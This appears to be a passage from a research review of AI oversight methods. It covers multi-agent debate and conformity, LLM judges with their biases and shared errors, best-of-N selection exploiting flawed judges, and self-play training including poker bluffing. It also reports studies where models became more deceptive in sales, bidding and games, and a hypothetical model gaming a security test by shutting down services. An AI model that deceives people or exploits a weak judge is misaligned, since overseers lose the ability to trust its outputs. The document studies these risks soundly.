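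These results come from 2023 models, but researchers have continued to question whether debate is worth using. *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) calls for better evaluation and for groups that mix different models. Du and colleagues found some support for mixing in a small test of 20 school problems, where Google's Bard solved 11, ChatGPT solved 14, and the two in discussion solved 17. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a review of 141 studies, finds that most share a narrow design in which every agent reads every other agent's full answer and a vote decides. According to the review, researchers adopted this design by convention, without systematically comparing it with others.

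### Why discussion adds so little

Voting works because separate attempts tend to fail on different problems. If each of three answers were right 76.7% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 86% of the time. Huang and colleagues measured 82.5%, because most attempts get some of the same problems wrong. Discussion makes the errors even less independent, because the agents have read each other's work, so it has to compensate by making individual answers better.

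*Debate or Vote* (2025) gives a mathematical reason to expect that debate won't make agents more accurate on average. Suppose each agent considers the right answer 60% likely and gives it 60% of the time. An agent that reads its peers' answers will then see the right one 60% of the time, which matches what it already believed, so its belief may rise or fall in any one discussion but does not change on average. A process like this, whose expected next value equals its current value, is called a martingale. A vote among many independent agents, by contrast, magnifies even a small lead for the right answer.

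This model counts each answer as a piece of evidence and leaves out the possibility that an agent spots the flaw in a bad argument. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) compares it with a theory by Hu and colleagues, in which discussion can beat the initial vote if the group starts with a correct seed and some other conditions hold. The disagreement is partly about whether models can recognise a correct argument. The 2023 evidence was discouraging. When Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 review its own answers to school problems twice, with no outside feedback, its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 89.0%.

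### Giving up right answers

The 2025 and 2026 studies examine how agents change one another's answers during discussion. In *The Cost of Consensus*, agents adopted the most common answer among their peers up to 85.5% of the time, and agreement within the group rose to 90.1% while accuracy fell below that of agents working alone. The study also reports an oracle gap of up to 32.3 percentage points, which is how much more accurate the group would be if it always chose a right answer when any agent had produced one. Discussion doesn't cause the whole gap, since a vote also discards a right answer that only one agent gives.

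A cleaner measure is how often a correct agent in the minority switches to the majority's wrong answer. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) reports this rate for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, under plain debate and under DEAR, a method in which agents learn which peers to consult and how to revise.

| Benchmark | Right minority gives way, plain debate | Right minority gives way, DEAR | Accuracy, plain debate | Accuracy, DEAR |
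|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 43.3% | 12.5% | 93.5% | 94.0% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 51.4% | 18.3% | 76.3% | 85.0% |
| ARC-C (school science) | 22.5% | 14.2% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 41.7% | 18.3% | 68.8% | 80.8% |

Conformity also helps, since under plain debate agents in a wrong minority switched to a correct majority's answer 65% to 79% of the time. This is useful when the majority is usually right, as on GSM8K, where correcting for conformity barely changes accuracy. Conformity does more harm on harder questions. Two other designs intended to improve debate made the problem worse on MATH-500, where agents with the right answer abandoned it about 71% of the time. These figures come from the inventors' own tests of DEAR on a single small model, so they are weak evidence about the strongest current systems.

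*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), a controlled study of logical reasoning, found the same pressure from majorities. Agents that began in a correct majority ended with the right answer more than 97% of the time, regardless of model. Agents not in a majority were better at keeping a right answer than at correcting a wrong one. In most of the debates that succeeded, an agent overturned a wrong consensus.

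*Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) measures how conformity affects the final vote. By the standard formula, three voters whose correctness has a correlation of ρ are equivalent to 3/(1 + 2ρ) independent voters, or 1.5 when ρ is 0.5. The study found that agents became substantially more correlated as they debated, and that the final majority was only slightly better than the majority of their first answers. Even this small gain may overstate the benefit of debate, because answers that a program could not parse counted as wrong and occurred mostly in the first round.

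DEAR is one of a growing number of trained versions of cooperative debate. *Beyond Answer Sharing* (2026) cites two more: a reinforcement-learning method that prepares models for multi-agent debate by having them debate themselves, and Latent Agents, which trains a model to carry out the debate internally. Training can give the agents a lasting reason to correct each other if it rewards correct answers, as it can on benchmarks with an answer key. The key then fills the role that the 2018 proposal gave to the opponent and the human judge, so this kind of training does not extend to questions whose answers nobody knows.

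### Judged as an accuracy method

The method of Du and colleagues has none of the four properties. The agents are copies of one model and decide by majority, so no weaker judge makes the final decision. They are not rewarded for exposing errors or penalized for agreeing to them. Nobody checks whether a model trained on the group's answers would keep the original model's values, and people have no part in the procedure, although they could read the transcript. Liang and colleagues' version has an opponent and a judge, but both are roles in a prompt, and the opponent is not rewarded for winning.

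Defenders of cooperative debate can fairly answer that Du and colleagues aimed to improve accuracy, not supervision. For accuracy, debate has some advantages that the comparisons with voting miss. Voting requires answers that match exactly, so Du and colleagues could not use it on their biographies of computer scientists. Debate raised the accuracy of those biographies from 66.0% to 73.8%, because agents tended to drop facts they disagreed on. Voting also fails when most attempts make the same mistake.

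Alignment researchers keep the two methods apart as well. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) distinguishes debates before a judge from the discussions of Du and colleagues, and tests only the first. But the defence does not cover every use of cooperative debate. Chen and colleagues, for example, list effective supervision of superhuman models among its promised benefits. An overseer who relied on it this way would have to treat agreement among the agents as evidence that they are right, and *From Debate to Decision* (2026) warns that they can converge unanimously on a wrong answer.

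## How strong the judge is when a language model grades

Cooperative debate mostly settles questions by vote. Many other methods rely on one model to judge another model's answer, a practice researchers call "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). Developers use these judgments to compare finished models and, increasingly, as the reward in training.

### Three ways to grade

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of language models as judges. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer. Pairwise comparison picks up smaller differences, but the number of pairs grows quickly, reaching 28 for eight answers. Single-answer grading takes fewer judgments, but its scores tend to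 shift more when the developer changes the judge. In both formats, the developer can also show the judge a reference answer.

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one particular question, and the judge decides whether the answer meets each one. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual formula for turning these decisions into a reward. For example, a rubric for a medical question might give 5 points for advising emergency care, 3 points for naming a drug interaction, and −2 points for recommending a dose. An answer that advises emergency care, misses the interaction and recommends no dose earns 5 points, plus 2 for avoiding the mistake. That is 7 of a possible 10 points, so its reward is 0.7. A model often writes the criteria too. For *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o wrote rubrics of 7 to 20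 items from reference answers.

A tournament turns pairwise verdicts into rewards. The model in training writes several answers, the judge compares them two at a time, and each answer's reward is its average result. *MENLO* (2025) uses this method to make text in 47 languages sound more native. *AudioRSI* (2026) uses it for reasoning about audio, with 1 point for a win and half a point for a tie. It also adds a separate reward for a correct final answer.

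### Which model judges which

In evaluation, the judge is usually a strong model. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) defines the practice as pairing "a powerful LLM" with judging instructions. In training, cost pushes developers towards smaller judges. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), for example, uses small judges for training and a much larger one to evaluate the result. Most training judges are still stronger than the model they grade. The table compares the training judges in four studies. The number before "B" is a model's size in billions of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets.

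| Study | Model in training | Judge that supplies the reward | Judge's strength relative to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B | Stronger |
| *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* | Qwen2.5-1.5B or Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-3B or GPT-OSS-20B | Stronger |
| *MENLO* | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B, with extra training as a judge | About equal |
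| *AudioRSI* | An audio reasoning model | A copy of the same model | Equal |

Mahmoud and colleagues call GPT-4o-mini a weak judge because it agreed with a panel of three leading models on only 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of both. This makes it weak compared with other judges. The judge in the 2018 proposal is weak compared with the debaters, whereas GPT-4o-mini is probably more capable than the 7B model it graded.

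Small judges sometimes do well. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained one model with a 1.7B judge and another with an 8B judge. The small judge used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a verdict from a model's internal activity, while the 8B judge wrote out its verdicts. Training with the small judge raised the model's average rubric score from 0.232 to 0.643, compared with 0.594 for the 8B judge. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), on a model that writes research reports, suggests a reason. It reports that agreement with human experts often depended more on the quality of the rubric than on the strength of the judge.

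This resembles amplification, since a rubric splits a hard question about quality into checks that a weaker judge can handle, but stronger models did the splitting. Xie and colleagues' small judge worked on a benchmark whose rubrics o3-mini and GPT-4o drew from the collections, and the judge for Step-DeepResearch learned from a strong model's scores and explanations.

Developers also rely on stronger models to choose the judge. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) compared five candidate judges with the majority verdict of GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 on 40 responses. This works as long as some model is clearly better than both the judge and the model in training.

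### What a strong judge hides

Debate is supposed to help a judge who would often be wrong alone. If a judge picks the right one of two answers 60% of the time alone and 85% of the time after a debate, the debate has added 25 percentage points of accuracy. A judge that is right 95% of the time alone can improve by only five points, and it will do well even if the debaters contribute nothing. In training, a strong judge's rewards are likewise mostly correct even without useful debate, so the model improves and the developers see no sign that the method would fail with a weaker judge. There was a hint of this in Liang and colleagues' translation test, where most of the gain from debate disappeared when a weaker model judged.

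A developer training the most capable model in existence cannot find a stronger judge. The options are people, a copy of the new model, or an older model. When an older model grades its successor, the judge is weaker than the model it grades, which is the problem debate was meant to solve.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) graded models by comparing their answers to multiple-choice questions with a judge model's own answers. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. They underrated more accurate models, because they rejected right answers to questions they had got wrong. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choices.

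For example, suppose an older model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and its successor answers the same 80 and ten more. As the judge, the older model rejects the ten extra right answers. On the ten questions that both get wrong, it accepts about six answers that match its own, so it scores its successor at about 86 instead of 90. This error matters more when the score is a reward, because on the 20 questions that the older model gets wrong, the successor can earn a reward only by repeating the older model's mistakes.

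This is a pessimistic case, because a judge may recognise a good answer that it could not have found. A model can also become more accurate than its supervisor. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, trained larger models on labels from smaller ones already trained on the task. Averaged over 15 tasks and 12 pairs of models, the larger models' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above their supervisors' 79.2%. Training on correct labels would have raised it to 86.3%. The gains were greatest where the two models made different mistakes.

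### Agreement with people, and known biases

In 2023 Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. They tested it partly on MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions with follow-ups. Newer judges score only slightly higher on this benchmark. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models released up to spring 2026, and the best agreed with human experts on about 85% of the pairs in which the experts had a preference.

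They argued that such figures overstate how reliable the judges are, because two raters agree on some pairs by chance. Cohen's κ corrects for this with the formula (a − c)/(1 − c), where a is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance, so guessing scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreement of 84.9% became a κ of 0.51. With two equally common verdicts, 85% agreement would give a κ of 0.70, so part of the drop to 0.51 probably comes from ties, which the raw figure excludes.

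A judge's agreement with human preferences is also a poor predictor of its ability to spot errors. On JudgeBench, which tests whether the judge can identify the objectively correct answer, Norman and colleagues measured a κ of 0.875 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.309 for GPT-4o, although the two models had similar scores on MT-Bench. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench.

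Judges can fail even on problems they can solve. In a small test by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to mathematics questions in 14 of 20 trials. It could solve at least one of these problems when asked separately, but the answers it was grading misled it. When given a reference solution, it failed in only 3 of 20 trials.

Researchers have measured three biases in particular:

- **Position.** Zheng and colleagues showed judges two similar answers and then swapped their order. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65.0% of cases, and Claude-v1 in 23.8%. Norman and colleagues measured how far the first answer's share of wins departs from one half when each pair appears in both orders. The departure was 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. Asking twice with the order swapped exposes the bias, and the developer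 can count a changed verdict as a tie. Asking again in the same order does not help. Qwen 3 8B was among the most consistent judges across repeated runs.
- **Length.** In 2023, Zheng and colleagues padded lists by restating their items, and GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each fell for the padding in 91.3% of cases, compared with 8.7% for GPT-4. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), GPT-4-Turbo, judging debates, favoured longer arguments over shorter, more truthful ones. By 2026 the correlation between length and verdict was close to zero for all 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested, though they used only one set of grading instructions. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that models judging both images and text were still more vulnerable to length than to position.
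- **Self-preference.** Compared with human judges, GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher and Claude-v1 gave its own a rate 25% higher. Zheng and colleagues thought their data too limited to establish a bias, but *MM-JudgeBias* reports the same tendency.

### Errors that judges share

Goel and colleagues found that judges favour other models that make mistakes similar to their own, so choosing a judge from another company to avoid self-preference is not enough. They had nine judges decide whether free-text answers from 39 models were correct. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the same questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%.

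Goel and colleagues measured the similarity of two models by how often the models agreed beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. The correlation between this measure and the judges' scores averaged 0.84. More accurate models tend to resemble strong judges more closely, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for accuracy. A copy of the model in training, like the critic in *AudioRSI*, is the extreme case of similarity, since it starts with all the same blind spots.

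Among 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard, mistakes also became more alike as capability rose. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same pattern among recent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better of two responses about 92% of the time on a standard test set. A majority vote of the three would have been right about 98% of the time if their errors were independent, but it was right 93.3% of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. On a set of safety-related comparisons, their average accuracy was 71%, and the majority vote's was 68%.

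Judges from different companies shared nearly as many errors as judges from the same company. The error correlation between a leading model and a small open model was much lower, at 0.07. Adding five small judges to six leading ones doubled the panel's effective size from 1.9 to 3.8 independent judges, though the three best judges alone still had the most accurate vote. Weak judges can therefore contribute information that strong ones lack, but adding a different type of system may not have the same benefit. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that cheaper, specialised decision models made many of the same errors as language models, and that the two kinds of judge agreed with each other more than with human labels.

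### Why average agreement is not robustness

A judge can agree well with reference scores overall and still be poor at choosing the best answer to one question. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt, because it was partly detecting which prompts received better answers in general. It chose the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice, partly because it gave identical scores to two answers in about two thirds of comparisons. In a separate test with pairs of answers, asking GPT-5 to compare them directly raised its share of the possible gain over random choice from 21% to 61%.

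Selecting the output a judge scores highest can also give worse results than choosing at random. Suppose a model writes medical summaries, and 1% of them cite an invented study. The judge scores every sound summary correctly but gives the flawed ones the highest scores, because the invented study makes them look well supported. On a random sample, the judge is right about 99% of the time. A developer who takes one summary at random has a 1% chance of getting a flawed one, but a developer who generates several and takes the highest-scoring one has a higher chance.

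Now suppose the developer generates 100 summaries and keeps the highest-scoring one (best-of-N). The chance that at least one has the flaw is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and in those cases the judge picks a flawed one. With 500 summaries, the chance of a flawed choice is over 99%. If only one summary in 1,000 had the flaw, the chance would be about 10% with 100 summaries and 63% with 1,000.

The result depends on where the judge ranks the flawed summaries. If it scored them no higher than sound ones, selection would pick them only about 1% of the time. Average agreement does not measure whether the judge overrates them, because they make up the same 1% of outputs either way. A robustness test has to search for outputs that the judge overrates, which is the opponent's job in the 2018 game. Training adds to the selection pressure by making whatever the judge rewards more common. In *From Accuracy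 to Robustness* (2025), the rewards from a 1.5B judge of mathematical answers diverged sharply from GPT-4o's verdicts after about 450 training steps.

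## Self-play games with a winner but no judge of truth

A developer can avoid an unreliable judge by training on games whose rules decide the winner. In self-play, one model plays both sides, and a program enforces the rules and determines who won. The training needs no answer key, and the opponent improves as fast as the model does. Debate has similar payoffs, and one model also plays both debaters in the experiments in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026). But unlike a poker program, which only counts chips, a debate judge has to decide whether an answer is correct.

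The best-known method of this kind is *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025). *SPIRAL* cites the backgammon program TD-Gammon and AlphaGo as precedents and does not cite the 2018 debate proposal, so it would be wrong to describe its lack of a truth-tracking judge as something lost from debate.

### How the training works

SPIRAL uses tic-tac-toe, a three-card game called Kuhn poker, and a negotiation game in which two players trade resources that they value differently. Training repeats the following loop:

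1. A program picks a game and describes the position to the model in text, along with the role it is playing.
2. The model writes out its reasoning and then a move. The program makes the move and shows the new position to the same model in the opposing role.
3. When the game ends, the winner gets 1 and the loser −1, or both get 0 for a draw. Individual moves earn nothing.
4. For each game and role, the program keeps a running average of results and subtracts it from the new result. If second players in poker have averaged 0.2, a win counts as 0.8 and a loss as −1.2.
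5. An update to the model makes everything it wrote in games with a positive score more likely, and everything it wrote in games with a negative score less likely.

The averages in step 4 keep the model from getting credit for a role's built-in advantage. Without them, the model stopped writing out its reasoning, and its math accuracy fell from 35% to 12%. Step 5 reinforces the reasoning together with the moves, so any line of thought that tends to precede a win becomes more common, whether or not it is sound.

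An earlier method, SPAG, used a word game called Adversarial Taboo. An attacker knows a secret word and tries to get a defender to say it unwittingly, while the defender tries to guess the word. In *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (2024), models first imitated GPT-4's play and then learned from games against themselves.

### Self-play against data and self-play with a checker

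Two other well-known methods use the name self-play but define success differently. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPIN, which starts from a set of reference answers. The previous version of the model answers the same questions, and the new version is trained to distinguish the two sets by making the reference answers more probable and the previous version's answers less probable. Training stops improving the model once its answers are indistinguishable from the reference answers. Success therefore means matching the reference answers, including their errors.

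In *Absolute Zero* (2025), by Zhao, Wu and colleagues, a model writes small programming tasks and then solves them. For example, it might write a function and an input, then predict the output. Running the code shows whether the prediction is right, so a persuasive wrong answer gets no reward. This makes Absolute Zero a form of RLVR in which the model also writes the exercises. The training improved mathematical reasoning without any human-written problems. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared a model trained this way with its base model by measuring how often at least one of several attempts succeeded. The trained model's performance did not exceed the base model's on this measure, which suggests that the training made good answers more frequent without enabling the model to produce new ones.

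### What the games improved

Liu and colleagues tested SPIRAL on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge. It raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model not yet trained to follow instructions, from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training the model to imitate 25,000 winning games by the larger Qwen3-32B raised the score only to 39.7%, and doubling the number of games did not help. The changing opponent in self-play also mattered. Self-play on Kuhn poker alone gave 43.4%, while training against a fixed Gemini model gave 33.4%. The model trained against Gemini went from winning 0% of its games against Gemini to winning 62.5%, but its reasoning did not improve.

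Training with an answer key (RLVR) on mathematics problems did slightly better than the games, raising the same model to 46.0%. SPIRAL training afterwards raised it to 47.9%. SPIRAL helped less when a model had already had other training. Three base models gained 8 to 10.5 points, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 2.0 and a model already trained to reason gained 1.4. Some of the large gains may therefore come from learning to answer questions carefully, which many kinds of training can teach.

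Two rival groups have since rerun SPIRAL, with mixed results. In *Stratagem*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) ran SPIRAL's published code on Qwen3-4B-Base. On Minerva Math, a set of science problems, the score rose from 24.3% to 42.3%, close to the original result. On AMC-23, a set of competition problems, it fell from 50% to 45%, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported a rise from 42.4% to 61.6%. The rerun's AMC-23 scores move in steps of 2.5 points, so the fall probably amounts to two problems. That is too few to show that SPIRAL does harm, but the rerun did not reproduce the gain.

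The second rerun is part of *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), in which a language model wrote 26 new zero-sum games. A second model programmed each game independently from its written rules, and the researchers rejected the game if the two versions ever produced different outcomes. In the first stage of training, a model imitated Qwen3-32B playing against itself (a form of distillation), and in the second it learned from self-play. For comparison, the researchers ran the same two stages with SPIRAL's three games and scoring method. The table gives average scores on 13 benchmarks.

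| Model | Untrained | SPIRAL's games, imitation only | SPIRAL's games, with self-play | GameSmith, imitation only | GameSmith, with self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5% | 60.6% | 62.5% | 62.5% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5% | 68.4% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 73.1% |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1% | 42.7% | 42.9% | 47.9% | 48.8% |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3% | 62.7% | 63.8% | 65.1% | 65.4% |

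GameSmith raised Qwen3-4B-Base by 19.4 points, mostly by having it imitate a stronger teacher model, while self-play supplied 2.4 points. Imitating the same teacher on ordinary reasoning problems, without games, brought the model to 60.8%, almost the same as imitating it on SPIRAL's games. SPIRAL's recipe left Mistral-Nemo slightly below its untrained score. This is not an exact replication of SPIRAL, which had no imitation stage, and a model that has already learned from a stronger one has less to gain from games. Another successor, *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), also relies on stronger players, taking its training data from search programs for board games.

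### Why a good poker player bluffs

Kuhn poker is simple enough to solve exactly. The deck has a Jack, a Queen and a King. Each player puts one chip in the pot and receives one card. Suppose the first player has the Queen and checks (declines to bet). If the second player also checks, the player with the higher card wins the pot. If the second player bets one more chip, the first player must either fold and lose one chip, or call by matching the bet. After a call, the player with the higher card wins two chips from the other.

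If the second player has the Jack, checking always loses one chip, but betting wins one if an opponent with the Queen folds. A second player who bets only with the King never wins that chip, and also earns less with the King, because an opponent with the Queen learns to fold to every bet.

The optimal strategy is to bet every time with the King and one time in three with the Jack. Three in four bets then come from the King and the rest from the Jack. An opponent with the Queen averages ¾ × (−2) + ¼ × 2 = −1 by calling, the same as by folding, and so cannot gain by always calling or always folding.

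When both sides play optimally, the second player wins an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand. A second player who never bets with the Jack loses an average of at least 1/18 of a chip per hand against a good opponent. The first player can play optimally without bluffing, but in SPIRAL the same model plays both roles, so in every poker game it also plays the role that requires bluffing.

Solving the game does not prove that training finds this strategy. *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker* (2025) provides some evidence that it can. Two agents, neither of them a language model, played a slightly larger poker game. One was trained by reinforcement learning, and the other computed its strategy from game theory. Both bluffed, and the trained agent bluffed more cautiously but succeeded more often.

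A poker bet is not a statement, and both players know bluffing is allowed, so bluffing is arguably not dishonest. Game theorists do class it as deception, though, as *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (2026) does with Kuhn poker. The argument is also weaker for games that models play in words. In the negotiation game, a player who exaggerates how much it values a resource may get a better trade, and an attacker in Adversarial Taboo has to hide what it is trying to do.

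In a debate before a competent judge, a stronger critic finds more of the proposer's lies, so the proposer gains less by lying. Kuhn poker is also zero-sum, but its payoffs do not favour honesty at any level of skill, and the optimal rate of bluffing is one time in three even against a perfect opponent.

### Does the bluffing stay in the game?

Supporters of game training can reply that games are only practice, from which the model learns general reasoning skills. Liu and colleagues have some evidence for this. They had GPT-4.1 classify the reasoning in 290 poker games and 46,792 solutions to mathematics problems. Late in training, the game-trained model worked through cases one by one in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions, which Liu and colleagues explained by noting that few mathematics problems involve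 decisions under uncertainty.

A habit learned in a game appears elsewhere when the new task resembles the game. Bluffing is therefore less likely to carry over to mathematics, which has no opponent to deceive, than to selling a product, negotiating a contract or defending an answer before a judge who cannot check it. The benchmarks in *SPIRAL*, *Stratagem* and *GameSmith* test mathematics, knowledge, logic, coding and skill at games. A model could become more deceptive in negotiations without scoring lower on any of the academic tests.

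Feng and colleagues tried to control which habits transfer. They worried that models would learn rules such as "King beats Queen", which are useless outside poker. GPT-4 therefore scores the reasoning in a sample of the games, and wins with more abstract reasoning keep more of their reward. This brings back a judge, one stronger than the 4B model in training, but it grades how general the reasoning is. A bluff based on a clear expected-value calculation would keep its full reward.

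*SPIRAL* comes closest to testing deception with Truth and Deception, a game that was not used in training. One player knows which of several statements is true and tries to mislead the other, who asks questions to find out. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the win rate of Qwen3-4B rose from 49.6% to 84.0% after training on all three games. Most of the rise is probably general competence at following a conversation and its rules, since a model trained only on tic-tac-toe, which involves no deception, reached 79.9%, and the ordinary instruction-tuned version of the model reached 75.5%. The win rate also does not distinguish skill at misleading from skill at seeing through an opponent.

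Other studies measured deception more directly, though not before and after training on games with fixed rules:

- El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, even though the instructions told the models to stay truthful. An audience is a fallible judge, however, so the result says more about judge hacking than about poker.
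- *Evolving Deception* (2026) had language models bid against each other for work. Their deception rate was above 84% even when the instructions did not mention deception, and explicit permission to deceive made some models lie more without winning more often.
- *Four Bridges* (2026) tested frontier models in a game designed to elicit deception. All of them deceived, at rates between 6% and 100% and 73% on average. The paper suggests that reinforcement learning may encourage deception where it raises the expected reward, but presents this as speculation. It also found that two methods for making models more honest, both developed for other settings, reduced deception in the game. Honesty can therefore carry over between settings, which makes it more plausible that dishonesty can too.

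A direct test would take few resources. Liu and colleagues trained separate models on tic-tac-toe, where both players see everything, and on Kuhn poker, where each player's card is hidden from the other. Researchers could give both models, and the model they started from, the same tests of honesty in sales, negotiation and question answering. If only the poker model became less honest, hidden information would be the likely cause. Developers could then leave out such games with a modest loss in performance, since training on tic-tac-toe alone raised the average benchmark score to 41.3% and achieved about 70% of the gain from training on all three games.

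### Attackers, defenders and a judge of safety

Self-play can also be used to make models safer. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), Liu, Jiang and colleagues had one model alternate between attacker and defender. The attacker writes prompts meant to provoke a harmful answer, and the defender answers them. A separate language model judges the safety of each answer, and the attacker is rewarded when the answer is unsafe.

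The argument for training an attacker and a defender against each other resembles the one for debate. At equilibrium, the attacker has no better prompt than the ones it already uses. If the defender can answer every prompt safely, its best strategy is to do so, because the attacker would exploit any exception. Training both sides together also prevents the attacker from specialising in the weaknesses of an outdated defender. In the experiments, the attackers found a wider variety of attacks than those trained against a fixed defender, and the defenders resisted attacks better than those trained against a fixed attacker.

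This method has a judge, and its zero-sum rewards favour safe answers as long as the judge recognises harm. But unlike a critic in debate, the attacker searches for difficult prompts and never points out to the judge what is wrong with an answer, so the judge must recognise harm unaided. The judge may be able to do this for instructions on building a weapon, which are fairly easy to recognise, but not for subtly wrong medical advice. The judge also assesses only safety, so a false but harmless answer wins, as does a refusal of a reasonable request, unless the developers add separate rewards for accuracy and helpfulness.

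## Automated verifiers in place of human approval

In safety self-play, a language model has to recognise a harmful answer without help. In other tasks, a program can check the result. Developers have built a training loop around such programs that closely resembles amplification, except that a program replaces the person in Christiano and colleagues' design.

### Searching with a checker and training on what passes

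In the first step of the loop, which corresponds to amplification, the model attempts each problem many times and the checker discards the attempts that fail. In the second, which corresponds to distillation, the developer trains the model on the attempts that passed. The improved model then begins the next round. If a model solves a certain kind of problem 20% of the time, at least one of eight independent attempts is right about 83% of the time (1 − 0.8⁸), so the model and checker together solve about four times as many of these problems as the model does with one attempt. Training moves part of this advantage into the model itself.

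Expert iteration uses this loop for board games, where the rules provide the check. In 2022, Eric Zelikman and colleagues applied it to language models with STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner). The model writes out its reasoning on questions with known answers, and the developer trains it on the reasoning that ended in the right answer. When the model fails, the developer shows it the answer and asks for reasoning that leads there. RLVR turns the check into a reward, so training also makes failed attempts less likely.

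An answer key checks only the final answer. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, a paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out that a model can reach the right answer through flawed logic or lucky errors. They add that models rewarded for final answers still often write invalid proofs and often accept invalid proofs with obvious flaws. Proof assistants such as Lean remove this weakness by checking every step, but the proof must be written in a formal language. Seed-Prover, a system that writes such proofs, solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO).

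Christiano and colleagues kept a person in the loop because they assumed that there was no external reward, whereas all these methods assume there is one. In its 2018 announcement, OpenAI illustrated the person's role with the example of securing a computer network. A person would split the job into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and combinations of the two, and keep splitting until someone only had to say whether one line in a log file looked suspicious. That person would also decide what a good defence is, including how much inconvenience it may cause.

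A developer using RLVR would write a test instead, such as whether any of 200 known attacks succeeds. The test catches a broken defence immediately, and a confident explanation doesn't change the result. But a model that stops every attack by shutting down half the network's services also passes, unless the developer thought to test for that. People still decide the goal when they write the test, before training, but nobody looks at how the model meets it.

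Replacing human approval with an automated verifier loses nothing where the test captures everything that matters, as in Go. The harder cases are those where the verifier replaces a judgement that people would otherwise make, such as whether an explanation is clear, a proof is rigorous, or an answer to an open-ended question is good.

### Prover-verifier games

Training on a reliable check can make a model's answers harder for people to judge. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics, rewarding only correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways, and later became largely unintelligible while still ending in the right answer. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs*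 (2024) reports that people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when judging these solutions as when judging less optimised ones.

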